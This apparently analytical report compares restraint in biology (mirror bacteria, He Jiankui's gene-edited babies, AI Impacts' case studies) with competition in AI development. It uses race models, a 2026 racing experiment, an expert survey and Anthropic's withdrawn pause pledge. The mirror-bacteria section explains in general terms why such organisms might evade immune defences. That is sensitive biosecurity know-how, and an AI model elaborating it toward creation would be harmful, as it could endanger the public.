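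Google feared losing users to Bing, but Microsoft's search engine had gained very little market share by October 2023, Fortune (2023) reports. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) adds that Nadella now put his earlier challenge down to "exuberance". He was testifying in an antitrust case against Google, so he had a motive to stress how hard Google was to compete with. Google could also argue that it kept its users because it responded quickly. Whether or not the fear was justified, it changed Google's behaviour, and nobody at the company could have known in December 2022 how little ground Bing would gain.

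### How Google releases models now

Google used a similar label two years later. On 25 March 2025 it gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In 2023 it had promised the White House to publish such information for every significant new model. When TechCrunch asked about the missing card, Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, said that Google considered the release "experimental" and that it had already tested the model for safety.

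Google published a short model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it contained little detail. During those three weeks, people were using the model while outsiders had no way to judge the tests. The delay doesn't prove that the testing was late or careless.

Google was more restrictive with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (Business Today, 2026) reports that only some customers could use it at first. The reason may have been safety, but it may also have been a shortage of computing power. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had also held back models, so making customers wait was much less risky for Google than it had been in the winter of 2022.

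## Mirror bacteria and gene-edited babies

When Google's reviewers objected to Bard, a rival chatbot already had millions of users. Biologists who worried about mirror bacteria had far more time. In December 2024, 38 researchers argued that nobody should make such bacteria, which they thought would not be possible for at least ten years. Biologists had also agreed to hold back from making gene-edited babies, but the technique was simple enough for one determined scientist to go ahead in 2018.

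### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed. Evolution works in small steps and could not flip them all at once, so such a cell could only come from a laboratory.

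*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 38 researchers in the journal *Science*, explains why mirror bacteria might be dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that help the immune system recognise an invader, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get through the skin, gut or lungs, and a healthy body clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host, even without any special ability to cause disease. Animals and plants could be just as vulnerable. In soil or water, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones.

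Mirror bacteria would struggle to use much of the food around them, because its molecules have the opposite handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on those alone. Scientists could try to make a mirror bacterium safe by engineering it to depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories. Adamala and colleagues argue that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that anyone who had the bacterium could remove the safeguard fairly easily.

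Nobody has a mirror bacterium to test, so all of this is inference from the behaviour of single molecules and ordinary microbes.

### Builders who changed their minds

Mirror life first drew enthusiasm for the same property that now causes alarm. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church, a Harvard geneticist, and the writer Ed Regis had proposed mirror organisms as a self-contained system that would not interact with the rest of life. One attraction was that industrial mirror organisms would resist infection and decay. In the early discussion, people missed how dangerous that resistance could be in something that reproduces on its own. Church later signed the warning.

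In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days choosing bold ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria became a leading candidate, as Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The foundation awarded about $3 million that year to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, some recipients of that grant signed the warning five years later.

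Also in 2019, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror life, a topic someone on its biosecurity staff had suggested. The builders' reluctance therefore came partly from an outsider funding research into the risks. Most of the 38 had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

Some of the critics knew how the work might be done, which made them harder to dismiss than critics who had never tried it. Kate Adamala, a biochemist who had worked towards mirror cells, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list the steps needed to build one.

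Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody permit or fund research aimed at making mirror bacteria, even with safeguards. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. But they asked for no new limits on individual mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and could serve as long-lasting drugs. This exempted the work with the clearest commercial value. One of the 38, Sebastian Oehm, co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, according to BBC Science Focus. The exemption also makes sense for safety, because a molecule can't reproduce.

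### Support and dissent since the warning

In spring 2025 two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Some of the people who signed control research money, but the statement doesn't bind any funder.

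Governments and international bodies also responded. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* lists an expert meeting called by the British government in January 2025, a report by a UNESCO bioethics committee, and conferences in Paris and Manchester. In September 2025 Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations. In July 2026 the research institute RAND went further, proposing a strategy, described in its *Mirror Life* (2026), to stop "anyone, anywhere" from creating mirror life. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, mentions another conference in Singapore that September. All of this is advice and does not make building a mirror bacterium a crime.

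Imperiale and Casadevall, two microbiologists outside the original group, reached a similar conclusion using a method they had developed for judging risky experiments on germs. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026), they found that mirror molecules were worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweighed the benefits.

Many researchers in Japan were less convinced. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting on synthetic cells in Tokyo in September 2025, where most participants saw no problem with creating mirror cells that people could control, such as fragile artificial ones kept in a laboratory. Yoshihiro Shimizu, who developed a system for making proteins outside cells that could be a key step towards mirror life, said he had considered mirror life one of the goals of his field. He thought the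 research should proceed if containment could guarantee safety. The two writers in Think Global Health that spring had known of no scientist whose long-term goal was to create mirror life, but Shimizu evidently still took the idea seriously.

The dissenters had scientific arguments too. At a second Japanese symposium, Chikara Furusawa, who studies how microbes evolve, pointed out that mirror bacteria could not swap genes with ordinary ones and might therefore adapt slowly. If they lacked the genes to make a few complex nutrients, they would probably die out before evolving them. This is a good reason to doubt that every escape would be a catastrophe, but it applies less well to a hardy strain that someone had engineered to live on the nutrients available.

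Experiments could settle some of this, and several Japanese participants wanted more of them. But many of the risks will remain unclear unless mirror life "comes into being", according to the notes of the British meeting. A fully convincing test may therefore require creating the mirror life that people are trying to avoid.

Most researchers at the Tokyo meeting also resisted banning an area of research when they imagined their own work falling within it. They may have been acting out of self-interest, or they may have known what would be lost under a ban. People whose current research could continue agreed more readily.

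### He Jiankui's experiment

Editing a human embryo did not require such a decade of preparation. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. He said he wanted to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited baby was later born to another couple. The three can pass the changes on to their own children, and nobody knew the long-term effects.

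An international summit organised by scientific academies, including China's, had agreed in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly supported it. He Jiankui's experiment met neither condition. The fathers had HIV, but the experiment offered little medical benefit because clinics already had ways to keep a father from infecting his child.

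Several American scientists knew about the project beforehand. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He's doctorate, was present when some of the parents gave their consent. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email and replied that he would rather not be kept informed. Researchers at Stanford raised concerns with He privately, and their university later cleared them of misconduct. But none of these people warned the public in time to stop the births, so He faced only private disapproval, which evidently had too few consequences to deter him.

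After the experiment became public, more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned it and his university dismissed him. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

He Jiankui does not regret the experiment. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн* relays a January 2026 interview with the New York Times in which he said that people had not been ready for it. The authorities have taken his passport, but he works in a Beijing laboratory, a sponsor provides him with a flat and a bodyguard, and he says a government-funded academy has offered him a job. He says that he now experiments only on mice, and that a scientist who used the technique to raise intelligence should go to prison.

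Yet nobody is known to have followed him. McCarthy (2026), in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, still calls him the first and only known researcher to engineer human embryos for implantation. Difficulty can't be the main reason. Benjamin Hurlbut, an academic who has known him for years, says in Avaz's *Kineski "doktor Frankenštajn" vjeruje da su ljudi sada spremni* that the work was not especially complex, and that the decision to implant the embryos set it apart. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to help deaf couples have edited babies, but there is no sign that he did. Other researchers could have succeeded in secret, since an edited baby looks like any other.

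The law and He's prison sentence probably deterred imitators, but gene editing also offered little benefit, since most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Investors have since begun to see a market. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they wanted to edit embryos to prevent disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million, some of it from Sam Altman, and said it would establish whether the technique was safe before trying to produce a baby. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports new editing of human embryos at the single-cell stage, which some scientists feared would embolden others.

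The taboo on inherited changes did not make researchers careful about gene editing in general. McCarthy describes a young girl who died after an experimental treatment at a leading Shanghai hospital in 2025. Her parents said they had paid $860,000 towards its development. The hospital's ethics board found that the treatment was "definitely related" to her death, but neither the doctors nor their institutions made it public. Unlike He, the doctors were established scientists at a prestigious university. Their treatment would not have affected future generations, so they could act recklessly without breaking the rule that He became infamous for breaking.

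### Valuable technologies left alone

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks restraint like that shown with mirror bacteria and gene-edited babies is common. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. She notes that countries mostly left human genetic modification alone without any explicit agreement, although it might have made them more competitive.

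AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has tried to study such cases systematically. It covers technologies that somebody could expect to gain a lot from but did not pursue, because of harms that would not fall directly on them. Researchers choose promising examples and answer a standard set of questions about what value was given up and why. By October 2023 they had investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

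The geoengineering study considers spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject until 2006, when the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained rare because most climate scientists opposed them, which made funding scarce, and because small environmental groups campaigned against particular projects.

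A prestigious scientist can evidently end a taboo as well as start one. Some people also ignore the taboo. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide, far too little to affect the climate, without waiting for climate scientists to approve.

Estimates of a trillion dollars in benefit to the world also don't show how much any one country or company would gain. The same study estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global benefit. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa says this uncertainty about who could capture the value is the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. For example, infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward and saved many lives, but Pfizer might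 have earned little extra from an earlier start.

Even the total value is uncertain. Korzekwa writes that faster vaccine trials might have saved many thousands of lives, while AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a range of 100,000 to a million.

The group's method can show that restraint is possible but not how often it happens, because the researchers looked for technologies that people had resisted. To estimate how often people hold back, they would also need a comparable list of tempting technologies that went ahead. Three cases are also too few to separate the effect of moral concern from the effects of cost, law and public fear. Nuclear power only partly fits the definition, since many countries built reactors and still run them.

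### How AI differs

The conditions that helped biologists hold back are mostly missing from AI development.

| Condition | Mirror bacteria | Edited babies in 2018 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Little, since mirror molecules hold most of the known value | Little | A great deal, and companies already earn it |
| Groups able to do it | None yet | Many, if a laboratory worked with a fertility clinic | A few leading companies, with others close behind |
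| Distance from a working product | At least a decade | None | None |
| Agreement on the danger | Broad, with serious dissent in Japan | Very broad | Much weaker |
| How visible the work is | Fairly visible, through papers and specialised orders | Easy to hide until a birth | Products are visible, but training and internal use are mostly private |

The economic pressure to build a technology depends partly on whether developers agree that it is dangerous. Grace argues that a technology that would ruin its maker is worthless to them, so there is no economic pressure to build it on purpose. If Adamala and colleagues are right, a mirror bacterium is such a technology, because its makers have the same kind of immune system as everyone else. It would not meet AI Impacts' definition of a resisted temptation, which covers harm to other people. Some employees of AI companies have called for slower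 development, but a developer who thinks they are wrong sees a valuable product that a competitor might sell first.

Korzekwa thinks social norms could still restrain AI, particularly if it needs large facilities that governments can track. He also gives three reasons they might fail. A data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built nuclear power station is easy to recognise. Many people have already built careers on AI, so a taboo on the whole subject would come too late. Partial restraint, like that on nuclear power, may not be enough if a single AI system could endanger everyone.

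He adds that medical regulators block valuable projects partly because they are blamed for disasters but get little credit for successes. Google's reviewers of Bard, by contrast, worked for a company that expected to profit from releasing it and could overrule them.

The mirror bacteria case therefore offers limited encouragement, because the scientists gave up only a distant ambition and some possible grants, and they kept the research most likely to make money. At the Tokyo meeting, people explained the rare success of the ban on human cloning in a similar way, saying that cloning's benefits were limited compared with the ethical objections. AI companies that held back would give up revenue they already earn.

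Despite this objection, the biologists' warning still has some value as evidence. Several of them abandoned a goal of their own after examining the danger, which shows that builders can become uneasy before it is too late. But it is unclear what they would have done if investors had been waiting and a rival had been a few months ahead.

Holding back could also come to mean giving up more. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, one of the 38, imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror life is completely safe and that the public can trust it to contain the organisms. At the Tokyo meeting, the chief scientist of a synthetic biology company discussed something less dangerous, a mirror version of the system for making proteins outside cells. Speaking personally, the scientist expected a company to sell it as long as there was demand, but only to authorised customers.

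## Races and lone builders: a model and an experiment

The biologists who gave up on mirror bacteria had no rival a few months behind them. A close rival can make a developer careless even when both dislike the risk and would happily slow down together. Caution can also fail without rivalry, because if many groups can build something, one of them may well misjudge the risk. Both problems can be modelled with fairly simple mathematics, and a recent experiment tested how several hundred people behaved in a small race for money.

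### Why careful rivals cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

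A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D (the paper writes Δ). If the leader chooses a safety level s, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. It would then succeed with a probability of almost s − D, so that is roughly what undercutting is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, which gives the runner-up an average of s(1 − e). It therefore undercuts the leader if

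s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake, which is D/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win with a level of 0.4, and it would prefer that to the expected payoff of 0.3 from losing. But if enmity is only 0.2, the lead divided by enmity (D/e) equals 1 and the leader can take full precautions. The leader can be safer in the second case because the teams mind losing less, while the lead, their skill and their fear of disaster are unchanged.

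If the two best teams are exactly level, D and safety are both zero, even if the teams only slightly dislike losing. This result is too extreme to take literally, since real developers can't trade precautions for speed so smoothly. The model also leaves out moral reluctance, because it assumes that a team feels no worse about causing a disaster than about suffering one that another team causes.

Armstrong and colleagues don't include reluctance in their model, but it is easy to add. Suppose a team that causes a disaster suffers an extra loss L, from guilt or court-ordered damages. The same reasoning then puts the leader's safety at (L + D + DL)/(L + e), with a maximum of 1. For a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and L = 0.5, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so a conscience can make a big difference even in a race. But L here is the runner-up's, because the runner-up decides whether to undercut the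 leader's safety. If the runner-up's L is zero, a scrupulous leader with the same lead must still lower its safety to 0.4 or lose the race.

### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average chance of disaster in three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 3.

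| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 40% |
| Own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, because a crowded field leaves the leader with a smaller lead. But when teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks. In that case, if skill matters enough, adding teams can make the race safer by making a weak team less likely to win.

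More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race in the model more dangerous. A team that knows nothing has to choose a safety level that makes sense on average, but a leader that knows a rival is right behind it will cut its precautions. It is always safest for teams to know nothing. When enmity is low and skill matters little, though, it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only about themselves.

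The paper suggested in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Companies now compare their models on public tests and can try each other's products on the day of release. Google hurried after the release of ChatGPT showed how it stood against OpenAI.

### When one builder is enough

The lone-builder problem can arise without a race, and even when nobody is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several groups that all want what is best for everyone. Each group estimates, with some random error, whether a project would do more good than harm. If the project is harmful and every group has a probability p of mistakenly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of N groups goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

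Suppose 20 groups could build a machine, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. There is therefore about a 64 percent chance that at least one group builds the machine, even though each group has only a 5 percent chance of building it.

Developers in a real group also differ in how reluctant they are. If 19 of the 20 each refuse with probability 0.99 and the last with probability 0.3, the chance that all refuse falls to about 25 percent. Making reluctant developers even more reluctant hardly helps if one developer is much less reluctant, as Clearview was with face search.

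Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting that a few would do little harm. Many other people could have done the same by then. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) mentions a more recent case, in which a single team synthesised the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome, although other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

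The figure of 36 percent assumes that the groups decide independently. If all 20 follow the same professional rule, their decisions will tend to go the same way. In the extreme case, where they all refuse or all go ahead, the chance that nobody builds the machine is 95 percent, even though no group has become more reluctant. A shared norm can also make each group more reluctant. If each group refuses with a probability of 0.995, all 20 will refuse about 90 percent of the time even when they decide independently. The agreement among biologists about mirror bacteria probably has both effects.

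The replaceability argument, that someone else will build the machine anyway, can push in the opposite direction. If every group accepts it, they may all go ahead for a reason that would have been false if they had all refused.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share and discuss their evidence, or each could consider what being the only one in favour would imply. An online essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, uses the second idea against the original argument and argues that rational people would hold back without a new principle. Its reasoning is that a person's decision to go ahead matters only if nobody else would, and in that case everyone else must think the project is a bad idea, which is strong evidence against it.

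That is correct in theory, and Bostrom and colleagues had already calculated how far such people should hold back. In their example, where the typical error in an estimate is 1, a group with one counterpart should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at above 0.54, and a group with three only if its estimate is above 1. But people would have to know roughly how many others could act, and to respect the others' judgement. A founder who thinks everyone else is timid will see their restraint as a business opportunity. The principle also covers only people trying to do good, while many developers want money or credit as well.

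Another critique, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that acting alone is often useful and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a fair warning against applying the principle to everything, since many good inventions came from people whose peers disapproved. The objection is weaker for a machine that nobody could recall after its release.

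The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced both problems at once. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might produce a chain reaction and an extraordinarily powerful explosion. He thought this was a threat to mankind and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which Bostrom and colleagues say triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. His belief about Germany had overcome his reluctance, but he later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb.

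### The 2026 experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and matched them in pairs. Each player took the role of a company racing the other for "technological supremacy".

In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps and earned a few more points. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so nobody could plan their moves around a known final round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

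Only winners could suffer a setback, which would lose them everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on their group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had played unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

As in the mathematical race, both players do better if both are careful than if neither is, but each is tempted to be slightly less careful than the other. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who always play safe get 59 points each, while two who always play unsafe can expect about 27 each. A player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who makes none can expect about 103.

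Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, players at both risk levels chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time.

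The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. This group played unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regressions. The 10 percent group also took part later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much the size of the risk matters.

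### Copying and falling behind

The paper's headline results come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, in which the researchers looked for patterns after their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern is that players copied each other. The odds of a player making an unsafe move were roughly twice as high after a rival had made one. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later, though this was only marginally significant in the fullest version of the analysis.

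A player may answer an unsafe move with another without enjoying risk, because staying safe while the other player moves faster means losing. If developers behave like this, one careless company could make a whole industry less careful without changing anyone's opinion of the danger.

However, the copying effect is much smaller and only marginally significant (p = 0.057) in the type of statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline tendency to play unsafe. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

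The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the main regressions, players took fewer risks when ahead and more when behind only if both players had played safe in the previous round. Even then, the effect is barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that leaves out players' opening moves (p = 0.113). Players who had just made an unsafe move seem, if anything, to have taken slightly more risks when they were ahead.

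The rules of the game may also explain part of the pattern. Losers faced no setback, so a player who was far behind risked little by making unsafe moves. The player would earn a few more points even after losing, and might win the prize by catching up. A company losing a real race has some of the same freedom because it has less to protect, but courts and customers can still punish it if its product hurts someone.

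There are bigger differences between this game and AI development:

- The prize was £2, and the whole session paid a fixed £2 plus a bonus of at most £5. People might be more careful with a company or a career at stake, or they might want the prize much more.
- A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A dangerous AI could also hurt the public, which gives a selfish developer less reason for care and a conscientious one more.
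- Every participant had a rival. Without a comparison group that played alone, the experiment can't show how many of the unsafe moves were due to competition at all.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they studied only private risk and that every player faced a rival. Their computer simulation, in which players adopt whichever strategy earns the most, reproduces the differences between the three groups. But it fits best when the players choose with a lot of randomness, so it adds only a little support.

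In the experiment, participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Ordinary people recruited from a website chose the unsafe move more often than not, and some did so when their chance of losing everything was as high as 90 percent. This gives reason to doubt that developers cut corners because the industry attracts gamblers, but it does not prove that racing makes AI companies reckless.

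### How experts rank the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

"Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race to deploy AI and release unsafe systems as a result. This risk tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5, with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

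These numbers are opinions, and probably pessimistic ones. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters do. The participants also rated only the risks they knew most about. When all of them chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, racing was not among the five most common answers. One reason may be that racing does its damage through other risks on the list, such as a company releasing a model with dangerous capabilities too soon. (Han was also an author of this study, so it isn't completely independent of the experiment.)

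The experts were more hopeful about racing than about several other dangers. They thought practical, affordable measures by companies and governments would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe to 7 percent, one of the largest reductions for any risk. With such measures, they still put the chance for dangerous capabilities at 12 percent. The survey didn't specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

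### What could reverse the incentive

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety. They described this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each has a reason not to go first. In the race model, that gain could be large. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the runner-up's is 0.2. If both promised to take full precautions, the leader would still win, but their expected payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5.

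Such a promise is hard to keep. Once the leader is taking full precautions, a runner-up that secretly dropped to a safety level just below 0.8 would win the race and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The leader can work this out too, so it will sign only if it can check what the runner-up is doing.

The finding that information makes races more dangerous concerns information about capability, whereas verifying an agreement requires information about precautions. An inspector could, in principle, confirm that a company had completed its safety tests without telling rivals how good its model was. In practice the two kinds of information would be hard to separate, because safety tests measure what a model can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI as they can count planes or missiles,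 and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong.

Liability doesn't require a company to trust its rivals or know anything about them. If every developer must pay for the harm it causes, L in the extended model rises for both the leader and the runner-up, whereas the leader's own conscience cannot raise the runner-up's L. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, an L of 1.5 brings the leader to full safety. If the two are level, no finite penalty achieves full safety, though a large one comes close.

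A penalty deters only a company that expects to be able to pay it. A start-up with little money may ignore the threat, and no company could pay the damages for a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues list mandatory insurance as a possible remedy. It might help with both problems, because a careless company would face a higher premium before anything went wrong. But insurers would need to tell which companies are careless, and they have almost no past disasters to learn from.

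Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. Even a share of the winner's profits would make losing less painful. Competition authorities might reasonably object if the largest companies did all this together, since customers benefit from some of that rivalry. Funders could also favour technical approaches in which cutting corners brings little extra speed, though someone would have to identify those approaches early enough.

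Governments can raise enmity as well as lower it. Rendall and colleagues describe a growing belief in Washington that the United States is in a race with China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If that were true, losing would be a disaster and enmity, e, would be close to 1. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States risks provoking the contest it fears. They recommend that the United States improve safety both on its own and through cooperation.

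They may be misjudging China's intentions, and an American government that acted on their advice would be taking a risk. But the opposite mistake is also harmful, and Rotblat made it. An agreement would let each side check on the other, if everyone who matters joins. Bostrom and colleagues note that when a plan needs unanimous consent, one refusal can block it, as vetoes often do in the UN Security Council. If 20 developers each had an independent 95 percent chance of signing a pact, the chance that all of them would sign is only about 36 percent.

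## Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer that expects an industry pact to fail can still promise to stop on its own. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and that it has long presented itself as more responsible than its rivals. The founders fear the technology they build, but they also run the company, so nobody above them can overrule their concerns.

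### Why worried people build it

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have.

In his version of the replaceability argument, Hinton claims only that refusing would have changed nothing. Anthropic's leaders go further and argue that refusing would make things worse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The feared rival can also be an American company. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company understood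 the risks but believed that someone less careful would get there first if it didn't.

Whether this justifies building depends on what the rival does next. Suppose that if a careful company stays out, a rival is certain to build a dangerous system and has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster with it. The careful company would have a 10 percent chance. If it enters and the rival gives up, the risk halves, and entering was right. But if the rival keeps going and the two risks are independent, the total risk rises to 28 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). The careful company then lowers the total risk only if its influence brings the rival's own risk below about 11 percent.

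The rival also has to be likely to build. If it has only an even chance of building, refusing carries a 10 percent risk, and the careful company would gain no safety even by replacing the rival completely. These figures leave out the benefits of AI, which favour building, and the effect on timing, which may favour refusing. Google's refusal to sell face search probably delayed the technology by several years, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT made Google hurry.

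Anthropic can point to some influence on its rivals. In the announcement of its revised safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that some companies built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and nobody can say how careful the others would have been without Anthropic. OpenAI did not stop developing AI. The case for Anthropic's existence therefore rests mostly on making its rivals safer by more than enough to offset the risk from its own models and the extra competition.

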